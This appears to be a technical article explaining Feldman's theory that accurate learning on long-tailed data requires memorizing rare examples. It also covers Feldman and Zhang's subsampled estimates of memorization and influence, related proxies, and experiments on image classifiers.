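# Memorization and the long tail: Feldman and Zhang's theory and their subsampled influence estimates

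## Measuring how much a model memorizes one training example

A classifier memorizes the label of a training example when it gets that label right only because the example was in its training data. Vitaly Feldman, then a researcher at Google, formally defined this in 2019. He also proposed a theory that accurate learning may require memorization because real data contains many rare kinds of example, and a learner often sees just one of each. In 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, also at Google, devised a way to measure memorization in neural networks by training thousands of models on random parts of a dataset. They also used the same models to find which training examples affect which predictions on new data.

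### The puzzle of fitted labels

The work started from a mismatch between theory and practice. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, noted that deep learning methods typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data but often only 50–80% on test data, which the model has not seen. Large datasets inevitably contain mislabeled pictures and pictures with no visible trace of their class, so a model with near-perfect training accuracy must have fitted most of those too. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues had already shown in 2017, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, that ordinary networks can fit randomly labeled pictures. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, training accuracy passed 90% with random labels.

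The best learning methods, including neural networks, fit even mislabeled training examples, which textbook accounts of overfitting do not predict. Those accounts bound the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the model's complexity. Fitting a mislabeled picture makes the model more complex without helping it on new pictures, so an algorithm tuned for accuracy on new data should leave such labels unfitted. But random forests and AdaBoost, two older methods that combine many simple classifiers, also reach their best test accuracy on many problems while fitting the training data perfectly. Theorists have proved that a perfect fit can be optimal under certain conditions. However, Feldman and Zhang (2020) pointed out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that some methods without a perfect fit are also optimal under those conditions, so the proofs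 give no reason to prefer fitting everything.

### Memorization score and influence

Let S be a dataset of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and let S∖i be the same dataset without example i. A training algorithm A turns a dataset into a model h. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so the definition compares probabilities. The memorization score of example i is

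mem(A, S, i) = Pr( h(xᵢ) = yᵢ ; h trained on S ) − Pr( h(xᵢ) = yᵢ ; h trained on S∖i ).

It is how much more often a model predicts the example's label correctly when the example is in the training set than when it is not. Influence is the same difference measured on any example z = (x, y), usually one from the test set:

infl(A, S, i, z) = Pr( h(x) = y ; h trained on S ) − Pr( h(x) = y ; h trained on S∖i ).

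An example's memorization score is its influence on itself. The score can range from −1 to 1, though Feldman expects practical algorithms to give values of zero or more. He suggests 0.5 as one possible cut-off for calling a label memorized; Feldman and Zhang later chose 0.25.

"Correctly" here means in agreement with the label in the dataset, right or wrong. Invented but realistic figures for three pictures that all carry the label "bee" show why fitting a label differs from memorizing it:

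| Training example | Predicts "bee" when trained on it | Predicts "bee" when trained without it | Memorization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: a bee on a flower | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Atypical: a blurred bee from an odd angle | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Mislabeled: a beetle | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The model fits all three labels but memorizes only those of the odd bee and the beetle, because the typical bee's label can be predicted from the other pictures. The memorization score is the error on an example when the model trains without it, minus the error when the model trains with it. The score is therefore high whenever the model fits a label that the rest of the data is not enough to predict. It does not distinguish the odd bee, which might help with similar bees later, from the beetle, which will not. Telling them apart requires measuring their influence on other examples.

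The average score over a dataset equals the generalization gap, which is the accuracy on the training data minus the accuracy on new data. Averaging the first term of the definition gives training accuracy. Averaging the second gives test accuracy, because each model is tested on an example it has never seen that comes from the same source as its training data. Feldman's Lemma 4.2 states this identity as an expectation over random datasets, though the printed formula has the sign reversed. The identity is exact except that the test accuracy is for models trained on n − 1 examples instead of n. A network with 99% accuracy on training data and 76% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.23, whatever the data looks like. Since the gap already gives the average, the new information is in how the score varies across individual examples.

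### Training on random subsets

The most direct way to apply the definition is leave-one-out, which means removing an example, retraining, and comparing the results. Each retrained model is either right or wrong about the missing example, so an estimate with standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. Runs without example i supply the second term only for example i, so the whole dataset of n examples takes about n/σ² runs. For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is 5 million runs.

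Feldman and Zhang's way out is to leave out many examples at once. Their Algorithm 1 works as follows.

1. Draw t random subsets of the training data, each with m of the n examples. The inclusion rate r = m/n was 0.7 in all their experiments.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Note for every model which training examples it saw and which training and test examples it classifies correctly.
4. For a given training example, sort the models into IN models, whose subset contained it, and OUT models, whose subset did not.
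5. Subtract the OUT models' accuracy on that example from the IN models' accuracy on it. The result is the memorization score. The same subtraction on a test example gives the influence on that test example.

With t = 4,000 and r = 0.7, each example has about 2,800 IN models and 1,200 OUT models. If 2,772 of the IN models and 300 of the OUT models classify the odd bee correctly, its memorization score is 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74.

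Only step 2 takes much computation. Every model is an IN model for 70% of the examples and an OUT model for the other 30%, so each run contributes to every score. Because the subsets are random, any other training example is about equally likely to be in the subset of an IN model or an OUT model, so its effect on the comparison cancels on average. CIFAR-100 is a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. On this dataset, 4,000 models yield 50,000 memorization scores and 500 million influence estimates.

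The resulting subsampled score is the average of infl(A, S′, i, z) over random subsets S′ of size m that contain example i. It measures the effect of adding the example to a random 70% of the data, whereas the leave-one-out score measures the effect of adding it to all the other examples.

### Error and cost

Lemma 2.1 in Feldman and Zhang's paper bounds the expected squared error of each estimate by

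1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2,

where p is the smaller of r and 1 − r. The first two terms reflect the sizes of the two groups of models, and the last covers the small chance that a group comes out far below its expected size. The number of examples n does not appear. For r = 0.7 and t = 4,000 the bound is about 0.0012, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.035.

The actual error is at most half the bound given by the proof. The proof uses half of the runs for the IN term and the other half for the OUT term, then allows for groups half as large as expected, whereas in practice Feldman and Zhang use every run for both terms. (The appendix misprints n − m + 1 as m − n + 1.) An accuracy estimated from N independent models has a variance of at most 1/(4N), so 2,800 IN and 1,200 OUT models give a worst-case standard error of about 0.017. For the 2,000 ImageNet models, it is 0.024. By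 the same formula, about 120 models would be enough to bring every score to σ = 0.1, while leave-one-out needs 5 million models to reach the same precision.

These guarantees hold for each pair of examples separately. Picking the largest of 500 million estimates favors those that are too high, and Feldman and Zhang set their threshold for a notable influence with this selection bias in mind.

The method still takes a lot of computation, judging by the training times Feldman and Zhang report on Nvidia's P100 chips. Each CIFAR-100 network took 160 passes through the data at 90 seconds each, or four hours, so 4,000 networks took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. Each ImageNet network took 100 half-hour passes on eight chips, or 400 GPU-hours, so 2,000 networks took 800,000 GPU-hours. Leave-one-out on CIFAR-100 would have taken about 20 million GPU-hours.

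### What subsampling changes

Training more models reduces the error in estimating the subsampled score, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the subsampled score and the leave-one-out score, which can be large.

Part of the difference between subsampled and full-data scores is a general upward shift. As with the full training set, the average subsampled score equals the generalization gap of models trained on m examples, and models trained on less data have larger gaps. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 networks reached about 76% test accuracy with all the training data and 72.3% with 70% of it. If both fit nearly all their training labels, the average score rises from about 0.24 to about 0.28.

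Near-duplicates, examples almost identical to the one in question, make a much bigger difference. Suppose that an example has k of them in the dataset, and that any one suffices for a model to predict it. An OUT model then fails only if its subset happens to contain none of the k, which has a probability of about (1 − r)^k. The score shrinks to that fraction of what it would be without duplicates. This is a calculation under a stated assumption, and it gives:

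| Near-duplicates | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |

A picture with one twin in the training set can look moderately memorized at r = 0.7 and strongly memorized at r = 0.25. Leave-one-out shows almost no memorization because the twin is always there for the model to learn from.

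Real near-duplicates are imperfect substitutes for one another. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records had four near-duplicates, each with one word or word fragment of the answer swapped. Measured by the model's loss (its penalty for a poor prediction), self-influence averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. The near-duplicates therefore left 35% of the effect, compared with the 6% calculated for perfect substitutes, apparently because each altered copy taught the model only part of the answer. Records with near-duplicates were also easier to extract. When prompted with the question, the model came much closer to their true answers. A low score may therefore mean that the model has learned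 a text well from several copies, so that removing one has little effect.

In CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten classes, Meeus and colleagues found a picture whose influence on itself was 0.6680 and whose near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The calculation predicts equal values for such a pair because either picture makes the other redundant.

Whether the score should drop for duplicated examples depends on its purpose. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of definitions, report the argument that leave-one-out suits the study of rare examples because it gives a low score to any example with a copy. This is a drawback for someone worried about what a model could reproduce, since the model may reproduce a duplicated example despite its low score.

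Few studies compare the two scores directly, because doing so takes a lot of compute. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) computed both for 150 CIFAR-100 images and found a correlation of 0.76. But they trained only one network on the full data and one without each image, so much of the disagreement may be due to chance. The correlation supports using the subsampled score to rank examples, but it is too noisy to show how much the two scores differ for individual examples.

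### Choosing the inclusion rate

A higher r brings the subsampled score closer to leave-one-out but leaves fewer OUT models. The number of runs needed for a given worst-case error is proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)), which is smallest at r = 0.5. Feldman and Zhang's choice of 0.7 requires only 19% more runs than 0.5 and brings each subset somewhat closer to the full dataset. An r of 0.9 requires nearly three times as many runs as 0.5, and 0.99 about 25 times as many. At r = 1 − 1/n, where each subset is missing one example, 1/(r(1 − r)) is about n, so the method requires as much computation as leave-one-out.

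Feldman and Zhang also remark that at r = 0.5 their quantity is closely related to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. It is closer to a different index, the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset equally and so puts most of the weight on subsets with about half the examples, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. Under the duplicate assumption above, an example with four near-duplicates gets a fifth of the effect by the Shapley value and a sixteenth at r = 0.5.

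In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) argue that a low inclusion rate, meaning small subsets, reveals the effect of large groups of similar examples because a whole group is then sometimes absent, while large subsets isolate predictions that depend on a few examples. In one case, their estimates from 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that estimates from 50% subsets missed, which fits the pattern in the table.

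### Regression in place of subtraction

Ilyas and colleagues also trained models on random subsets but analyzed the results differently. For one fixed target image, each trained model provides a list of zeros and ones marking which training examples it saw, and an outcome. The outcome is the margin, the model's raw output for the right class minus its highest output for a wrong class, which holds more information than whether the model was right. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list by giving each training example a weight, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They call the fitted function a datamodel.

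Feldman and Zhang subtract two averages to get the influence of one example, so the random presence or absence of the other examples adds noise to the result. A regression reduces this noise by accounting for all the examples together. This advantage disappears with unlimited models. Ilyas and colleagues proved that at r = 0.5 a plain regression on right-or-wrong outcomes converges to Feldman and Zhang's influences, up to a constant factor. With a practical number of models, datamodels predicted outcomes better than Feldman and Zhang's estimates on every measure Ilyas and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, the predicted margins for new random subsets correlated above 0.99 with the actual average margins.

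Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks to fit their datamodels. Each took 17 seconds on a newer chip, Nvidia's A100, for a total of about 1,400 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of Feldman and Zhang's figure for 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100. Datamodels do not replace the memorization score, because they leave out an example's influence on itself. When the target is a training image, Ilyas and colleagues fit the regression only to models that were not trained on it, so the weights measure only what other examples contribute.

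### Cheaper proxies

Even fast retraining takes too much compute for large models, so many researchers have looked for a substitute that needs only one training run. The oldest is the influence function, a formula from statistics that uses the slopes and curvature of the loss at the trained model to approximate the effect of removing an example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that this approximation becomes less accurate in deep networks, where its mathematical assumptions fail. Usynin and colleagues cite several findings that influence functions correlate poorly with leave-one-out results, and they recommend retraining whenever enough compute is available.

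Newer proxies measure how a model responds to an example during training. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves as the input changes slightly, averaged this over training, and found high similarity with the scores that Feldman and Zhang had released. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an example's loss over the course of training. They report that this takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the retraining-based method and adds none to an ordinary training run, and they use the result to find mislabeled examples and duplicates. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) presents the averaged loss as an efficient substitute for a score that requires a prohibitive amount of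 computation. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* instead accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, based on the observation that models learn highly memorized examples late. Kozal and colleagues use the training step after which the model never again gets the example wrong, and report a correlation of 0.81 with the subsampled score.

These different quantities agree with the score because it mostly reflects how hard an example is to predict from the rest of the data, and hard examples have high losses and take long to learn. Networks fit almost every training label, so the IN accuracy is close to 1 nearly everywhere, and the score is roughly one minus the OUT accuracy. The proxies should disagree with the score for an example that the model fails to fit even after training on it, since its accumulated loss is high and its memorization score is near zero.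 They also give only one number per example, which doesn't show which test predictions the example affects.

A further limit, seen in image generators, is that loss curvature can be a poor guide to how much a model memorizes a single image. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained generators on small sets of photographs and tracked the curvature of the loss. Averaged over the training images, curvature rose along with the share of generated pictures that were copies, and heavy copying began when this average diverged from the curvature on held-out images. But in the generator trained on 128 celebrity portraits, every training picture eventually came out as a copy, some more often than others, and a picture's curvature did not predict how often.

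## Why rare examples make memorization necessary

Networks fit many labels that they could not have predicted from the rest of the data. Feldman's explanation is that a learner cannot distinguish the labels that will help on new data from those that won't, so memorizing all of them gives the best predictions.

### What one example leaves unknown

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples with the same label, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. In a long-tailed dataset, rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the data. The training set then contains many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation. If a singleton's label can't be predicted from the other examples, a model can fit that label only by memorizing it.

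How much memorizing an example improves accuracy depends on its subpopulation's frequency, meaning its share of all data, not just the training set. In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation with frequency 1/n has one example on average. Memorizing that example can make the whole subpopulation predictable, which raises accuracy on new data by up to 1/n, and a dataset may contain thousands of such subpopulations. Memorizing an example from a subpopulation with frequency 1/n² improves accuracy by almost nothing. But the learner has only one example in either case and cannot distinguish the two, so it has to memorize both kinds to get the gains from the first.

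In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from n/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/n². A subpopulation with frequency 1/n appears exactly once with probability about 1/e, or 0.37, which gives about 0.18n singletons. Nearly every example from the rarer half is also a singleton, which adds about 0.5n. About 27% of the singletons (0.18 out of 0.68) therefore come from the more frequent subpopulations and are worth memorizing, and the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation is about 0.27/n. An algorithm that gets 0.5n singletons wrong on the training set loses 0.5n × 0.27/n, or about 13 percentage points of accuracy. If it knew the frequencies, it could ignore the rarer half and lose at most 1/n.

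### The cost of an unfitted example

Feldman's model has N points with no structure, each standing for a subpopulation. Each point independently gets a frequency from a list of possible values, called the prior, and the frequencies are rescaled to add up to 1. The labels come from a separate prior. The learner gets n labeled examples but isn't told which point has which frequency. Its excess error is its expected error, averaged over frequencies, labels and datasets, minus the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach from n examples.

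Theorem 2.3 gives a lower bound on the excess error:

excess error ≥ E[ Σ τ_ℓ × (number of points seen exactly ℓ times that the model gets wrong) ],

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, …, n and τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a point seen ℓ times. For singletons,

τ₁ = E[ α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ] / E[ α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ ],

where α is the frequency of a random point. The chance that a point with frequency α appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency weighted by that chance.

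In the proof, the expected error is a sum with one term per point. Each term is the probability that the prediction is wrong times the point's expected frequency. The two factors can be multiplied because frequencies and labels come from separate priors and stay independent given the data. A singleton has expected frequency τ₁ and its true label is in the data, so predicting it wrongly adds τ₁ to the expected error. For a point outside the training set, no algorithm can do better than guess the most likely label. The best algorithm therefore fits every training example, which it can do without knowing the prior over frequencies.

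### Zipf's law with 50,000 examples

Under Zipf's law, a standard model of long tails, the i-th most common point has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Feldman gives results for N = n = 50,000, and a short calculation reproduces them. The frequencies are αᵢ = c/i, where c = 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ 0.0877. For small α, (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to e^(−nα). Substituting u = nα and replacing the sums by integrals gives

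Σ αᵢ e^(−nαᵢ) ≈ c ∫ e^(−u)/u du ≈ 0.0877 × 1.942 ≈ 0.170,

Σ αᵢ² e^(−nαᵢ) ≈ (c/n) ∫ e^(−u) du = (c/n) e^(−c) ≈ 0.080/n,

with both integrals running from c to infinity. Their ratio is τ₁ ≈ 0.47/n, about five times the frequency of the rarest point (0.09/n).

The first sum is also the expected share of singletons in the sample, 17%, or about 8,500 examples. To a close approximation, it is the share of new data from points that never appeared in training, where every algorithm has to guess. Missing all the singletons would cost 0.170n × 0.47/n, or 0.080. With equally likely labels, random guesses get some of them right:

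| | Ten classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a guess is wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lowest possible error | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Excess error from guessing on all singletons | 7.2% | 4.0% |

Even when there are many singletons, failing to fit them adds little error if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n (Feldman's Lemma 2.7). Suppose that n is 50,000 and half of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies of at most 1/(2n²), while all the others have frequencies above 25/n. About half of the training examples are then singletons, but fitting none of them raises the error by at most 1/n, or 0.002 percentage points. The theory therefore requires a tail with substantial weight around 1/n, a frequency that depends on the size of the dataset.

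### Wrong labels and real pictures

With noisy labels, a singleton's label may be wrong, but it can still be the best guess available. Theorem 2.4 multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a confidence margin. The margin is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the likeliest alternative, or zero if that difference is negative. (The printed formula has "min" where it needs "max", which would make the bound trivial.) If 20% of labels are replaced with uniformly random ones and all classes are equally likely, the margin is 0.8, so the 7.2% in the table becomes 5.8%. Memorizing a particular wrong label does not help, but a policy of memorizing singletons still does. In a well-represented subpopulation, however, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm.

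The exact same picture almost never recurs in real data, so a model could change its answer on only one training picture with no effect on its accuracy. Memorization helps only if it carries over to similar pictures, a condition Feldman calls subpopulation coupling. For a singleton, the distribution of the model's predictions on the training example may differ from the distribution on a random member of its subpopulation by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Theorem 3.2 multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by λ₁.

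The theorem is correct for an algorithm that always gets the example wrong, but too strong for one that gets it wrong only with probability q. In that case, the definition of coupling guarantees an error rate of at least q − (1 − λ₁) on the subpopulation, which is weaker than the theorem's bound of λ₁q. For example, if q and λ₁ are both 0.5, the model could get the training example wrong half the time and still predict the rest of the subpopulation perfectly. The two bounds are nearly equal when λ₁ is close to 1.

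If the subpopulations form well-separated clusters, coupling is complete (λ₁ = 1) for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that keep a wide margin between classes, if the data has enough dimensions. For round clusters with random centers, about n² dimensions suffice for n training examples, which is billions when n is 50,000. Feldman extends the argument to neural networks by analogy, because their last layer behaves somewhat like both kinds of classifier.

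### Assumptions that carry the argument

The argument depends most on the assumption that a singleton's label cannot be learned from the other data. Theorem 2.3 is about fitting, and fitting an example requires memorizing it only if the model would get the label wrong without training on that example. Feldman allows that this may happen either because the other data does not determine the label or because it contains a pattern that no efficient algorithm can find. A model that already recognizes birds in general may classify a rare species correctly without having trained on it, and then it does not need to memorize the example.

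In the model, every subpopulation also has a single label, and subpopulations don't overlap. If a subpopulation had mixed labels, one example would reveal less about the rest of the group. Feldman expects the basic argument to hold with some overlap, since seeing an example still raises the expected frequency of its subpopulation.

Finally, the error is an average over a prior in which a point's appearance contains no information about its frequency. In real data, it may. For example, a learner that could recognize pictures of pure static as useless could skip them without increasing its error. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* criticizes existing theory for not separating valid but atypical examples from noise. A learner in Feldman's model cannot separate them, so the objection is really to the assumption that appearance is uninformative.

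### The price of limiting memorization

Compression and regularization, which penalizes complex models, can both roughly cap an algorithm's memorization scores at some value γ, because fitting an unpredictable label usually makes a model more complex. With such a cap, if the best guess at a singleton's label is right with probability g, the algorithm gets the singleton wrong with probability at least 1 − g − γ. Without label noise, each singleton then adds at least τ₁(1 − g − γ) to the expected error. In the ten-class Zipf example, a cap of 0.5 adds at least 0.080 × 0.4, or 3.2 percentage points.

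Differential privacy also limits memorization. It requires that changing one training example change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Feldman needs only a weak form, which protects the labels and applies to one prediction at a time. By Theorem 4.8, an algorithm that satisfies it has at most an e^ε g + δ probability of predicting a singleton's label correctly. For ten equally likely classes, ε = 1 and negligible δ, this limit is 27%, and the excess error in the Zipf example is at least 5.9 percentage points. Once e^ε reaches the number of classes, at ε ≈ 2.3 for ten, the theorem no longer implies any loss of accuracy, though weaker privacy guarantees may still cause some.

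The cost can differ between groups. Feldman compares problems with ten classes, Zipf frequencies and memorization scores capped at 0.5:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Cost of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.113 | 0.035 |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.107 | 0.031 |

If the groups in the first two rows are combined into one dataset of 60,000 examples, the same cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. A group with as many examples but more varied data, as in the third row, also loses about twice as much accuracy. Feldman suggests balancing the losses by using a looser cap for the group that loses more, although with differential privacy this would give that group weaker protection.

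The integrals from the Zipf example give a formula for the last column, 0.4c × e^(−cn/N), which shows how more data removes the extra error. With 5,000 subpopulations and 500,000 examples, even the rarest subpopulation would appear about 11 times on average, and the cap would add less than one in a million to the error rate. More data from a fixed set of subpopulations therefore removes the need to memorize singletons. But if larger datasets keep bringing in new rare subpopulations, the extra error can persist.

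*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar imbalance between classes using ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with few training pictures for some classes. A penalty that stopped the network from memorizing kept it from learning classes with fewer than 80 training pictures, while the effect on larger classes was mixed. The result is in the predicted direction, but the penalty evidently suppresses more than the memorization of singletons, since it blocked the learning of classes with dozens of examples.

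### Necessary rather than harmless

The earlier proofs showed only that a perfect fit can be harmless, whereas in Feldman's model, failing to fit the training data increases error on new data. Theories of implicit regularization, the tendency of training to favor simple solutions, explain which of the many perfectly fitting models training finds, but not why training should aim for a perfect fit.

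Another proposal was that fitting the training data perfectly makes gradient-based training faster. Feldman objects that perfect fitting does not seem to change training speed much, and that nearest-neighbor methods also tend to fit their data perfectly without gradient-based training.

In Feldman's model, an algorithm that chose how much to memorize by minimizing a standard error bound would make the wrong choice and fit no singletons. Such a bound ignores the frequency prior, so it has to hold even if every singleton comes from an extremely rare subpopulation, where memorizing it is useless.

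### Memorizing whole inputs

Feldman's theorems are about labels, but language models also memorize addresses and phone numbers that seem irrelevant to their task. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2021) that such memorization can also be unavoidable. They count the bits of information a model contains about its training data beyond what the data distribution reveals. For some problems with n examples of d bits each, every near-optimal learner must retain a constant fraction of all nd bits.

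In one of their problems, each subpopulation has a small random set of fixed bits, the other bits are random in each example, and the learner has to recognize new members. When a subpopulation has only one training example, the learner cannot tell which bits are fixed, so it has to store much of the string, including mostly random bits. In another problem, a simple version of text prediction, each subpopulation has a reference string, each example is a prefix of that string, and the learner has to predict the next bit. By their formula for the noiseless version with one example, a learner whose error is within one percentage point of the best possible must retain at least 86% of the example's bits on average.

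This matters for private learning because an accurate model may have to store the most sensitive details, those of unique examples from small groups. However, the result does not show that an attacker could efficiently extract them. The proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images.

Their argument depends on singletons, and a second example from the same subpopulation weakens it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) works out how fast the need for memorization falls as examples are added. Their learner has ℓ examples from a cluster and must distinguish new members from background data. A new member resembles the old ones only weakly, across many features, so each bit stored about the training examples provides a small fraction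 of a bit about the new one. Accurate prediction requires a roughly fixed amount of information about the new member, so the learner has to store a lot about the training examples.

For bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in d dimensions, a learner with ℓ examples must memorize on the order of d/ℓ bits, and simple algorithms come close to this for ℓ up to about √d. In the coin-flip problem from 2021, the requirement falls much faster, roughly by a factor of four with each additional example. More examples let the learner average out the noise and keep only the most informative features.

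The 2025 bounds of Feldman and colleagues also apply to mixtures of many clusters, where each cluster contributes according to how many examples it has. With k equally common clusters and about k examples, many clusters have a single example, and the 2021 argument applies. With k log k examples, almost no clusters have just one, so the 2021 argument gives no meaningful bound, but the 2025 bounds still require d/log k bits of memorization for each Gaussian cluster, up to logarithmic factors. Memorization can remain necessary for rare subpopulations even when they have more than one example.

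Results from another setting limit how far this generalizes. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) examines problems where an observer of the trained model can pick out its training examples from a list of candidates. Randomly projecting and compressing such a model, the paper's main construction, removes this kind of memorization and keeps the generalization error comparable. The overview in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) concludes that the need to memorize depends heavily on how memorization is defined and how the model is represented.

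### Combining rare features

In Feldman's model, memorizing an example helps only with new examples from the same subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that it can also help with new combinations of rare features. In their linear model, each example contains a few common or rare features, and its label is a weighted sum of them. Most examples that contain a rare feature contain only one. Once the learner knows the weights of the common features, it can subtract their contribution from the label to find the rare feature's weight, even if that feature appeared only once. It can then predict labels for combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training. With noisy labels, each rare feature seen once adds an error of about the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor.

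They tested the idea on networks that add the values of three pictures of handwritten digits. Ten characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9, appeared once each in the training data, and each test input included two of them. Three networks that processed each picture separately had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised these losses to between 0.64 and 2.87, although training losses stayed at or below about 0.05. A network that mixed the three pictures from the first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. Memorization therefore helped only when the network's design let it combine what it had learned.

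The test reused the same ten character pictures, so it measured whether the networks could combine memorized values, not whether they could recognize a new drawing of a rare character. Weight decay may also have harmed the networks in ways other than limiting memorization. Zhou and colleagues add that memorizing a rare feature can make a network worse at combining features if the rare feature is mislabeled or appears with another feature only by coincidence.

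## Testing the theory on image and text classifiers

Nobody knows the subpopulations of a real dataset or their frequencies, so researchers cannot check Feldman's theorem directly. Feldman and Zhang instead tested one of its consequences. If memorizing a singleton helps a model predict the rest of its subpopulation, many memorized training examples should each raise accuracy on a few similar test examples. Most of these test examples should also depend on only one training example, since a learner cannot distinguish singletons from useless outliers.

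### Finding high-influence pairs

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST (small pictures of handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. They used these networks to estimate influence, then selected high-influence pairs. Each pair has a training example with a memorization score of at least 0.25 and a test example of the same class that it influences by at least 0.15.

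Chance alone should produce almost no such pairs, even among ImageNet's roughly 64 million same-class combinations of a training and a test image, because the 0.15 threshold is at least six standard errors. Selection bias still matters for pairs close to the threshold, so Feldman and Zhang ran the selection twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time. They got 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each set were also in the other. Three other network designs gave similar results on CIFAR-100, with larger differences where the designs differed more in accuracy.

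The full selection gave these counts:

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test examples in them | Share of test set | Test examples with only one influential training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs, which fits the theory because its pictures vary little and each class has thousands of them.

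The counts in the last column show that many test images depend on a single training image, but not that this is more common than depending on several. If several training images could each make a test image predictable on their own, they reduce one another's influence, as near-duplicates do. With three such images, each has an influence of at most 0.09, which is below the threshold. The method therefore misses most test images that have several good matches in the training data.

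### What the influential examples are worth

On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples have a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these examples and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang suggest that removing random examples hurts accuracy less because most are easy and add nothing. The memorized examples help more on average, though some are useless. Among the highest-scoring images, they found atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

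A narrower test on CIFAR-100 removed only the training examples in high-influence pairs. There are at most 1,015 such examples, or 2% of the training set. Averaged over 100 runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. This drop is about two-thirds as large as the drop from randomly removing 30% of the data.

The 888 test examples in the pairs accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, with their accuracy falling from 72.14% to 45.38%. Feldman and Zhang had picked these examples for their dependence on the removed ones, so a large drop was expected. The drop of less than 0.2 points on the other 9,112 test examples is more informative. The removed examples had helped with particular test images and contributed almost nothing to the rest, as the theory predicts for members of rare subpopulations.

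### Near-duplicates in the test set

Some of these pairs exist only because of how the datasets were built. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or from photos taken together, especially in CIFAR-100. If a fifth of the CIFAR-100 pairs are of this kind, they account for at least a third of the 2.38 points.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper thought that near-duplicates across the training and test sets might explain the whole result. The reviewer argued that in a truly long-tailed dataset, an outlier in the training set would be very unlikely to have a match in the test set. The theory would then matter much less for datasets without near-duplicates.

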